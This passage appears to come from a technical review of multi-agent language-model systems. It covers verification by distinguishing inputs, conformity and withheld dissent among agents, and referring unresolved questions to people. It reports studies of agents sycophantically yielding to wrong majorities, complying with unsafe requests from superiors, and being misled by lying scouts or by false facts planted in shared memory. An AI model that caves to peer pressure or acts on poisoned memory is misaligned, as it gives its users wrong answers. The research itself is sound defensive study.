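| Independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| With the checker, replacing old beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| With the checker, keeping old beliefs | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| With varied plans as well | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

The checker accounted for most of the gain in maths but almost none of it on the hardest research tasks. It also did little to raise the share of errors that agents corrected, which rose sharply only when the agents had to try different plans.

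The four agents with *ExComm* beat eight independent agents by just 0.5 points in maths and 2 points in research. They cost less but took about ten minutes per problem instead of eight.

### Comparing an answer with its strongest rival

Both systems let the model decide what would count as evidence for or against an answer. *ORBITER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring predictions in advance. It predicts which parcel a courier will collect next. Nine prediction methods rank the waiting orders, and a language model investigates where the rankings conflict. Whenever the model requests a check, it must name a candidate, its rival and the result that would change the comparison between them.

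In one case from Shanghai, a courier had 18 orders to choose from. Six methods picked Order 1, which was 376 metres away and due in 8 minutes. Two picked Order 2, which was 62 metres away, and one picked Order 3, which was closer still. The model made three checks:

- The deadline for Order 1 was real. This supported the majority but did not rule out collecting Order 2 on the way.
- Order 2 was in an area with more orders waiting.
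- Collecting Order 2 first would add only 13 metres to the trip, and the courier would still reach Order 1 in under four minutes.

The third check was the useful one because it tested whether Order 1's urgency meant the courier had to go there first. The model chose Order 2, as the courier had.

*ORBITER* labels each candidate answer as supported, contradicted, contested (evidence on both sides) or untested, and does not eliminate an answer when evidence goes against it. This suits the task because a check can show that a route is feasible but cannot prove that a particular courier will take it. Before the system commits to an answer, a second model confirms that the answer has supporting evidence and has been compared with its strongest rival.

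The system predicted the next order correctly 54.8% of the time on average across four cities, compared with 50.1% for the best single method. Replacing the investigation with a weighted combination of the nine rankings cut accuracy by about 6%, or 3.4 points. Letting the model decide in one pass, without following up on unresolved conflicts, cut accuracy by about 4%. Removing the prediction methods cut accuracy by 38%, so the investigation was useful only because other methods had already found good candidates.

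### Inputs that tell two programs apart

Programs are easier to test than documents because a computer can run them. Suppose two agents have each written a program that finds the median of a list. Both programs return 3 for the list 1, 3, 5, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 one returns 2 and the other returns 2.5. The second list is a distinguishing input, which shows that at least one program is wrong, but somebody still has to check the specification to decide which.

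Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, had a model search for such inputs:

1. The model writes 16 programs and revises each up to twice, using the example tests that come with the problem.
2. It writes some inputs. The system runs the programs on them and groups those that give the same outputs.
3. For each pair of groups, the model writes new inputs intended to make a program from one group behave differently from a program from the other.
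4. The system runs both programs, and the model reads the outputs and picks the better program.
5. The final answer comes from the group with the most wins.

This raised GPT-4o mini's score on a set of programming problems from 40.9% to 61.3%. A majority vote scored 46.6%, and revising a single program scored 51.7%. Most of the gain came from writing and revising many programs. When the researchers compared only ways of choosing among finished programs, the differences were smaller:

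| How the system chose a program | Average over four models |
|---|---|
| At random from those that passed the example tests | 53.8% |
| By the number of model-written tests passed | 55.3% |
| By asking a model to compare the code | 55.7% |
| By distinguishing inputs | 57.5% |

The paper reports an average of 53.1% for model-written tests, but the four results in its table average 55.3%. An ordinary test needs both an input and an expected output, and models often get the expected output wrong. With a distinguishing input, the programs supply the outputs, and the model only has to judge between them.

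In *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini each wrote a program to solve the same problem, then wrote an input meant to make the other's program fail. The system ran both programs on these inputs, and each model used the results to revise its own code. On the easiest of three sets of problems, Claude's success rate rose from 45% to 57% and GPT-4o mini's from 29% to 45%. In an ordinary debate with a moderator, they reached 50% and 38%.

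In one of the researchers' examples, the ordinary debaters argued about an algorithm's speed and overlooked the error that made it fail. A test input with duplicate numbers exposed that error. The models also did worse when they criticized each other's code without writing test inputs.

Some of *DebateCoder*'s advantage came before the debate began, when the models corrected their programs with example tests. For Claude, this step produced more than half of the rise in the share of tests passed on the easiest problems. The system also benefited from running half of the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop, and few teams would have such tests with the correct outputs.

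Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use distinguishing inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds them by fuzzing, without using a language model. Fuzzing software repeatedly alters an input and saves the versions that reach new parts of a program. The system runs every candidate program on the saved inputs, groups the programs by behaviour and picks a typical one from the largest group. It performed as well as or better than earlier methods while using about 4% as many input tokens.

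Choosing this way takes little compute, but it is still a vote. The system compares the programs' behavior rather than their code, so if most of them make the same mistake, the wrong group wins. In *S\**, the model can choose the smaller group after seeing the outputs, but it may misjudge those outputs.

### Competing hypotheses in debugging

Anthropic's instructions for the faulty app tell agents to try to disprove each other's theories and record whatever consensus emerges. The manual gives anchoring as another reason for this set-up. An investigator that has explored one theory tends to interpret later evidence in light of it, whereas separate agents can each start from a different theory. According to the manual, the theory that survives is "much more likely to be the actual root cause".

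Anthropic gives no measurements to support this. The feature is experimental and off by default, and the company warns that teams use far more tokens than a single agent. The closest evidence is from VeriHarness, which benefited from checking disputed claims against the files. But its agents did not argue, and its tasks did not involve finding the cause of a fault.

The instructions also let agents try to disprove a theory by argument alone, and asking for consensus encourages them to agree even if they have tested nothing. A developer could tell each agent to name a result that would prove its own theory wrong, then have another agent try to produce that result. To help enforce this, developers can have the tool run a program whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete. The program can block completion unless a condition is met, such as a test output having been saved.

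### How tests fail

Two answers can agree on everything the team tests and still differ elsewhere. CodeContests, a set of competition problems, provides an average of 2 example tests per problem and uses 202 hidden ones for scoring, so passing the examples proves little. Even with distinguishing inputs, *S\** chose a correct program for only 23.0% of these problems, although GPT-4o mini had written at least one for 28.5%. He and colleagues' system fuzzes just one of the candidate programs, so the saved inputs may never trigger a special case that another candidate handles differently.

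Tests can also favour the agent that wrote them. If an agent misunderstands the task, its test will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and its answer will pass. *DebateCoder* avoids this by having the opponent write the input, but the opponent can write an unfair one. The system therefore runs the input on the opponent's own program and asks for a new input if that program reports an error. This catches malformed inputs, but it does not show that the opponent's output is right. A resolver or checker that has not proposed an answer has less reason to favour one.

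A mistaken assumption can go undetected through any number of tests if everyone shares it. In the VeriHarness experiments, 34% of the claims on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. The challenger was meant to catch such errors, but in about 70% of the cases it missed, it had verified a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. Two of the sets of guides that Opus wrote for itself include a related warning that recomputing a figure and getting the same answer as everyone else does not confirm it. Both calculations may use the wrong file or the wrong definition.

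The debugging example also assumes that only one thing is wrong. If the loop and the server are both faulty, the app will still exit after a developer forces the loop to repeat. The team would then rule out the loop, repair the server and find that the app still exits. To guard against this, the team can test combinations of fixes, or at least confirm that the final repair works before it stops investigating.

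Noisy results make it risky to drop an answer after one failed prediction. Suppose forcing the loop gives a misleading result one time in ten. The expected information gain falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, and if the app stays open, the probability that the loop was to blame rises from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of to 1. A second run with the same result would raise it to nearly 0.99, but only if errors in the two runs are independent. If a faulty test machine caused the first misleading result, it may well cause the second. Runs that crash before producing a result, like some of those in *ARIA*, are not evidence for any of the answers and need separate treatment.

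A team cannot settle every disagreement with a test. A server may have deleted the relevant logs, the only realistic experiment may put customers' data at risk, or the agents may disagree about how much delay is acceptable. In these cases, the team has to leave the question open or refer it to someone with the access or authority to decide.

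## Rules that put accuracy before politeness

A team can debate or test a disagreement only while the agents that disagree keep saying so. Suppose Agent B has a network log showing that the server disconnects before the app closes, but Agents A and C both blame the loop. Agent B reads their answers and changes its own to match, though nobody has shown it a flaw in the log or in its reasoning. The team now agrees on the wrong answer.

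An agent conforms when it changes its stated answer because others disagree, without new evidence. It withholds dissent if it states the group's answer but gives a different one when told that nobody will see it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is addressing, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Researchers usually study sycophancy towards human users, but rank can have a similar effect between agents. In an experiment described in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, researchers gave models roles such as manager and employee. Agents in the junior roles gave way more readily and complied more often with unsafe requests from superiors.

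### Following the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people simple questions about the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which reports a similar test of AI models.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed models an image and two possible answers, followed by the replies of up to ten other "participants". The models answered correctly when they saw no replies. When all the replies were wrong, most models became steadily more likely to give the wrong answer as the number of replies grew, and some gave it almost every time. The effect was much weaker if even a fifth of the replies were correct, and it almost vanished if half were.

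*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) also found that a dissenter greatly reduces conformity. In one of its tests, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when six other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and 32.6% of the time when only three did. Conformity changed sharply between a majority of five and a unanimous six, so an agent that keeps to a right answer can help others do the same.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Other agents' answers are evidence, and a model that doesn't know they come from a script has some reason to trust ten matching replies, especially on a hard question. Bellina and colleagues found more conformity on harder images. But most of the models they tested also conformed more when told that their answer would be public, even though that gave them no evidence about which answer was correct. The models could reply only with a single letter, so they had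 no room to work through the question.

Following the majority is useful when the choice is arbitrary. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of agents choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and chose again. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the majority strongly even in groups of 1,000.

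*Science Advances* published this study in 2026. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on it and on follow-up work suggesting that the same tendency can spread wrong answers and unsafe values. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives an example from programming, where agents might keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

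One of the later studies adds the model's own leaning to the mathematics. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first opinion closely follows

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and $h$ is the model's own leaning.

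For example, let $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If only 5 of 50 agents hold it, $m = -0.8$ and the next agent picks it about 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who already hold it, so the opinion the model is biased towards tends to stay in the minority.

The same thing happened in simulations. When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided on a question about gender classification, every group moved to the same side. When about 90% of the agents started on the other side, nearly every group ended on that side. But on renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups came to favour renewables regardless of how they started. These were questions of opinion, and the agents exchanged no reasons, so the results do not show how often a wrong majority would defeat a good argument.

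When a question has a right answer, agents that know it can have more influence. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages. On maths questions, communication raised accuracy, and the agents with the correct answer influenced the others most.

### When agents withhold dissent

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, a paper from September 2026, offers an explanation for why discussion sometimes rescues a team from a wrong majority and sometimes doesn't. Its mathematical model describes agents choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and it combines four behaviours:

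- **Withholding.** If most of the answers an agent sees contradict its own, it states the majority's answer with probability $c$.
- **Internalization.** If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$.
- **Reconsideration.** If it states its own answer, it may reconsider. The probability is $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
- **Correction.** If it reconsiders, it arrives at the right answer with probability $r$.

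Suppose that almost everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, a right agent stays silent and is won over with probability $ca$. If it speaks instead, its dissent brings others to the right answer at a rate of $\rho r$, but their disagreement turns the agent itself wrong at a rate of $\rho(1-r)$. The net gain from speaking is $\gamma = \rho r - \rho(1-r) = \rho(2r-1)$. Each round therefore multiplies the number of right agents by about

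$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is greater than 1, which means that $(1-c)\gamma > ca$. Rearranging this gives the highest rate of withholding at which the team can still recover:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

If $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, then $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1 \approx 0.55$. The team can recover as long as agents withhold less than 55% of the time. If agents adopt the majority's answer more readily, with $a = 0.9$, the limit falls to 40%. If they never adopt it, even frequent withholding only slows the recovery. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others, since a lone dissenter would otherwise count as a majority.

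To measure these rates, the researchers gave five agents on an imaginary hiring panel different facts about two candidates. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could share one of its facts. A separate prompt asked for its recommendation again and told it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. Nine models did this under three conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt added |
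|---|---|
| Honesty | Give your honest answer even if everyone disagrees. "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." |
| No instruction | Nothing |
| Cohesion | Defer to the group unless certain that it is wrong. "Publicly contradicting the group is costly here." |

Agents withheld the least dissent under the honesty instruction and the most under the cohesion instruction. Discussion improved accuracy more when agents withheld less relative to their team's own limit. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* found the same pattern on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but no clear pattern on questions that combine facts from several documents.

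To test whether withholding was a cause, the researchers recorded their predictions and then had software overwrite the agents' public answers. Discussion brought almost no gain when every agent had to state the majority's answer. When agents had to state their private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini gained. The other three models tested were already giving the same answer in public and in private, so the overwriting changed little.

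An instruction to speak up can't help much if agents already say what they think but are too easily persuaded. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, yet they stayed above their limit under all three conditions because they often adopted the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to share the facts that supported their own choice and hold back those that pointed to the right one. Switching reasoning off, or turning it to the lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. But reasoning often helps an agent get the right answer in the first place, so limiting it isn't a good general policy.

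The measure of withholding compares an agent's public answer with its private answer from the round before, so it wrongly counts an agent as withholding when a new fact changed its mind. The formula also leaves out shared facts, which is probably why teams recovered from wrong majorities more often than it predicted.

### What remains after an agent gives way

Asking an agent for a private answer still relies on what it writes. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model instead. Their questions required an intermediate fact that nobody stated. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must identify Spain before answering Madrid. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

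As the agent began its second answer, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into a ranking of words it is ready to produce. They measured how often the original premise (here, Spain) was among the top 100 words and subtracted the figure for an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means the original premise appeared there as often as the unrelated one. They then repeated the test with the agent's first answer replaced by the words "(answer submitted)".

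| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only the agents that gave in. In three of the four models, these agents still represented Spain internally while answering Rome. Llama barely did so unless its first answer was hidden from it.

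This does not show that the agents secretly believed their first answer, because the model can work out the premise again from the question. Ni and Zou say that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. They also tried strengthening the premise inside agents that had given in. At the most effective setting, this brought back the original answer for 41% of Qwen3.5-4B agents, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. The effect was smaller in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models.

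Three of the models gave in to their peers less when they could see their own first answers, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in much less. Llama gave in more, possibly because its prompt, unlike the others, put the peers' messages where the user's normally go, which may have made it more deferential. A designer should probably show agents their earlier answers but check the effect on the model in use.

Agents also gave in far more often when their peers' arguments named the wrong country as well as the wrong capital (49% of Qwen3.6-27B agents and 97% of Llama agents) than when they named the right country but the wrong capital (6% and 8%). Having agents write out the intermediate facts before they answer might therefore make them harder to mislead, although the experiment did not test this.

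Reading the model's internal state did not improve decisions. When three copies of each model debated freely, voting on the answers they represented internally was slightly less accurate after the first exchange than voting on the answers they stated. With Qwen3.5-4B, for example, accuracy was 71% for internal answers and 76% for stated answers.

### Courtesy without concession

Agent B can be friendly without changing its answer. It can thank Agent A for reading the code, agree that the loop is badly written, and still maintain that the server closed the connection first.

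In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured tone and answers separately. Teams of two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. For each reply, Qian prompted the agent to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and stress-test the other's position. The agent then wrote a reply, rated how much it agreed with the argument it was replying to, and gave its current answer to the question.

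Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. The text of the replies changed as well. A separate model that saw neither the ratings nor the instructions gave the same rating as the agent 82% to 92% of the time. Yet Qian found that an agent's first and last answers were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

A lead agent that judges a dispute by how polite the messages are could mistake politeness for agreement when the answers still differ, or mistake hostility for serious conflict when an agent was only told to be hostile. Collecting each agent's current answer in a separate field would work better, but it would still miss changes in how strongly an agent endorses its explanation. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its answer but went from "completely" to "mostly" endorsing its earlier explanation.

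The experiment used opinion questions, which have no right answers, so it cannot show whether friendly or hostile teams are more accurate. Agents' positions may also be less stable on questions of fact, where they often change their answers in debate. But the results suggest that developers can ask agents to be courteous without making them abandon their positions.

### Rules from companies and prompts

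The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 sets general rules for how they should behave. Under these rules, Claude should treat other agents as colleagues. It should be courteous and extend reasonable good faith, but also raise disagreements and remain suitably guarded. Claude may phrase things tactfully, as long as the tact does not mislead.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against sycophancy. The assistant may acknowledge or sympathize with the reasons for a user's view, but it should not change its position solely to agree. On objective questions, the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. The rule covers how the assistant responds to users, so a developer who wants agents to treat each other the same way may need to instruct them to do so.

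Both documents separate tone from substance, but neither includes a procedure for deciding when another agent's objection is good enough. Knowing the principle may not be sufficient either. Anthropic reports that every model in its 2026 experiments with groups of agents understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but lacked the disposition to act on this without prompting.

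The prompt in *HCP-MAD*, the system in which two agents debate and call in others if they get stuck, does include a procedure:

1. The agent sees its own previous answer and the other agent's answer and reasoning.
2. It checks its own reasoning step by step.
3. It may change its answer only if it finds "a SPECIFIC ERROR" there. The other agent's disagreement or confidence is not a reason to change.
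4. If it is unsure, it keeps its answer.
5. It writes "KEEP" or "CHANGE", followed by the error it found or a statement that it found none.

The last step helps the rest of the team because anyone can check whether the error is real. An agent that changed its answer only to agree with the others would have to invent an error.

On MMLU, the large set of exam questions, the system rarely lost right answers:

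| Change from first to final answer | Ordinary debate | Vote over repeated answers | *HCP-MAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 14.85% | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| Wrong to right | 6.11% | 3.93% | 6.38% |

These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the rule contributes. The system also pairs two different models and stops at once if their first answers match, which alone prevents many harmful changes. The contrast with ordinary debate may also be exaggerated, because the figures for ordinary debate imply a final accuracy of about 73%, while the paper reports 78% for ordinary debate with one of the models and 84% with the other.

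Read literally, the rule is also too narrow. Agent B may reason correctly from its log and then learn that the log is from the wrong day. It should then change its answer, even though its reasoning contained no error. A better rule would require an agent that changes its answer to name either a specific error or a new piece of evidence.

### The opposite error

A rule against giving way can make agents stubborn. If an agent has kept the same answer for two rounds, *HCP-MAD* tells it that this suggests high confidence and that it should be extra cautious about changing. But an agent can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In one of the paper's examples, two agents work out how many hours a man spends writing letters each week. One correctly answers three and the other answers six. Neither changes its answer for two rounds, and the system has to bring in five more agents, most of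 which answer three.

Stubborn agents can do more damage when the others are inclined to conform. In simulations of opinion pairs, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 ordinary agents and added 35 that never changed their position. The group adopted the stubborn agents' position and kept it after those agents had left. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

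Developers can also train agents to tell good persuasion from bad. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal generated branching conversations between models and trained on cases where an agent should accept a correction as well as cases where it should resist a false one. Models trained only to resist also rejected good corrections, while those trained on both did best on a mixture of the two. The balanced training also helped teams that paired a strong model with a weak one. Their results had depended heavily on which model spoke first, but after the training the stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one's performance.

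The models in that work are now old, but later training has a similar aim. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues trained debaters that learned to report their confidence accurately and to consider one another's reports, which gives an agent a reason to defer to some peers and not others.

An experiment by Anthropic shows why agents need to make this distinction. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of several routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report.

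Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies, one that trusted every report equally and one that ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In this experiment, the scout that contradicts the others is usually the liar, so the listener should learn to discount it. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, where each agent held facts that the others lacked, the group could succeed only if it listened to a lone member with a decisive fact. Making agents more sceptical of outliers would therefore help with the first task and hurt with the second. If a team's lone dissenters are right half the time, an agent will be right half the time whether it always follows them or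 never does.

Better judgement can improve both results, since Mythos 5 did best in both experiments. Anthropic also suggests looking at how human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount the testimony of people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and people who lose a reputation for honesty are worse off for it. A team of agents could record whose earlier claims proved correct when checked, and ask any dissenter for the document or test result behind its claim. The agents would also need some overlap in what they can see, because if only one scout can see a road, the listener can't tell a false report that the road is closed from a true one.

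## Keeping unresolved positions and referring them to people

A team should not force an answer if the evidence needed to settle the question is missing or conflicting, or if the question depends on values. It often makes sense to record the disagreement as open and refer it to a person, who will need the record to decide.

The person who should get the question depends on why it is open. An engineer with access to the backups may be able to recover a missing log or find out why two logs of the same minute show different events. A choice between speed and safety should go to whoever is responsible for the release.

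### What to write down

Suppose a developer has turned off saving in the app that exits after one message, and the app still exits. Agent C drops its theory that the disk is to blame, but Agents A and B still disagree. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does the app exit after one message? |
| Positions | Agent A: the loop that waits for messages ends after its first pass. Agent B: the server hangs up after its first reply. |
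| Evidence | For A: the source code of the loop. For B: a network log that shows the connection closing just before the exit. |
| Tests tried | Saving turned off: the app still exited, which counts against the disk. Loop forced to repeat: the test crashed before the first message, so there is no result. |
| What would settle it | Connecting the app to a stand-in server that never hangs up. The agents lack the security certificate for this. |
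| Who decides | The engineer who runs the server and can issue the certificate. |
| Until then | Do not close the bug report or ship a fix that assumes either cause. |

The decision whether to ship a version with automatic reconnection tonight needs a separate record, because a different person makes it and testing against the stand-in server cannot settle it.

Some research systems keep similar records. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. It labels each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown, which separates conflicting evidence from missing evidence. It also attaches a short quotation from the source and rejects any "supported" claim that lacks one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes mathematical research agents that record failed approaches, the exact point where each failed, and the conditions under which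 a variant might still work.

### Keeping falsified and untried ideas

A record of a failed idea can lead agents to rule out related ideas that haven't been tried. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store designed to avoid this. Each agent attempts one task and posts what it learned to a forum, where other agents can challenge it with evidence. A model then condenses the posts into notes for new agents, which have no memory of their own. The notes mark the exact hypothesis that failed as "FALSIFIED" and list related ones as "UNTRIED".

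In one visual puzzle, an agent assumed that a marker above a rectangle meant the rectangle stayed the same. It failed, and warned the others against assuming that markers control shapes. Another agent disagreed and pointed to a solved puzzle in which the marker's position determined the direction of movement. The notes therefore ruled out only the failed rule and listed several other ways the marker might matter. A new agent read them and correctly worked out that the rectangle extends towards the marker.

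Some disagreements stayed open. In one, agents working on a program for a board of hexagons disagreed about how to find a cell's neighbours. Ten successive generations of agents failed to solve the task, and the store kept both positions with the evidence for and against each.

Explicit disagreement appeared in only 73 of 1,354 forum posts from one set of runs. The system solved more tasks than its rivals (86.7% of one set of visual puzzles, compared with 70%), but these comparisons do not measure how much of the gain came from keeping disagreements.

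Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested records of failure more directly. After an agent failed a scientific programming task, a separate agent recorded what the first had tried, what went wrong, how widely the failure applied and what to do next. The next agent had to adopt or reject each record and give a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6% of the tasks on the first try, 31.6% on a second try without a record, and 36.8% on a second try with one record. If there were 38 tasks, which would fit these percentages, the gain was only two tasks.

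### Passing contradictions on to the agents

When two stored facts conflict, many shared memory systems pick one, often the newer, and pass only that one on to agents. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compares this with passing on all the conflicting facts, using a system called DebateGraph.

DebateGraph stores facts from long conversations, along with who wrote each one and when. The researchers took 122 questions that a single stored fact could answer and planted a false rival to each fact, dated 30 days later so that software that prefers newer facts would choose it. Three agents running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then debated each question for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. The researchers varied only whether the agents received the top-ranked fact alone or all the competing facts with their writers, trust scores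 and amount of evidence.

The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the team included, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if the correct answer is "May 2023" and the team answers "early May 2023", then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.8$.

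| | Top-ranked fact only | All rival facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Successful attacks | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

F1 rose by 0.340 (95% confidence interval 0.267 to 0.414) at almost no extra cost. Resistance to the lies explains only part of this gain. Even if each of the 15 attacks that no longer succeeded had raised a score from 0 to 1, the average would have risen by just 0.12. The researchers had planted lies about the exact facts that answered the questions, so a list of contradictions probably also showed the agents where to look. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, where many contradictions have nothing to do with the question.

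The first run missed most of the effect because DebateGraph considered at most 40 stored facts per question, a limit the researchers had chosen in advance. That limit excluded the planted contradiction for 39 of the 51 questions, and the gain across all 51 was only 0.084. The larger figures come from a second run with more poisoned questions and a limit of 200 facts.

The other mechanisms that Khan and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy, and with the higher limit two of them reduced it:

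- A filter scored each new fact by how well it connected to what the store already contained. At first it rejected none of the 122 lies, and after repairs it rejected 3. Every lie used a name that was already in the store, while only 53% of the true answers did. The filter lowered F1 by 0.075, mainly because it also marked older facts as out of date, including true ones.
- Another component chose how to search the store for each question. Letting it consider where the facts came from lowered F1 by 0.096.
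- Giving trusted facts more weight in the search, or considering whether a fact was still current when ranking rivals, made no clear difference.

On questions about Wikipedia articles, passing contradictions on to the agents raised F1 by 0.111 in the 33 of 100 cases where one reached them, but the gain over all 100 was too small to be conclusive. Giving the agents the whole conversation was still more accurate than any method of searching the store, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

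### Deciding which questions to refer

Agents that see all the evidence may still be unsure. The team can then abstain, which means that it gives no answer of its own, and refer the question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, offer a rule for this called conformal social choice. It works on multiple-choice questions:

1. The agents debate for a fixed number of rounds, and each gives a probability for every option.
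2. The system averages these, so that option $y$ gets $P(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi_i(y)$, where $\pi_i(y)$ is the probability from agent $i$ and $N$ is the number of agents.
3. The agents also debate $n$ practice questions with known answers. For each of these, the system calculates the score $1 - P(\text{correct answer})$.
4. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, called $\hat{q}$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the team will tolerate.
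5. For a new question, it keeps every option with $P(y) \geq 1 - \hat{q}$. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose a team has records of 99 past faults with known causes and sets $\alpha = 0.05$. It takes the 95th-lowest score, which might be 0.8, so an option needs an average probability of at least 0.2 to make the shortlist. If the agents' averages are 0.55 for the server, 0.30 for the loop and 0.15 for the disk, a developer gets a shortlist of the server and the loop. If the average for the server is 0.85, only the server qualifies, and the team acts on it.

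The rule guarantees the shortlist contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if the agents are overconfident. It assumes the practice questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A team that calibrated the rule on last year's faults could lose the guarantee after rewriting the app. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ it does not mean 95% of the answers the system acts on are right. The guarantee does not apply if the debate stops as soon as one option remains.

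The researchers used that kind of early stopping when they measured how many questions the system could decide alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated ten-option exam questions, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The table compares the rule with acting as soon as all the agents agree. The accuracy figures cover the questions each method decided before the last round.

| Field | Left to people | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with consensus |
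|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Health | 65.8% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Psychology | 45.9% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Economics | 26.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Chemistry | 21.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Maths | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

Across all eight fields, the system left about 37% of the questions to people. It was more accurate in most fields because it declined the harder questions, not because its agents reasoned better. In law, it decided so few questions that the 90.0% figure is based on about 30.

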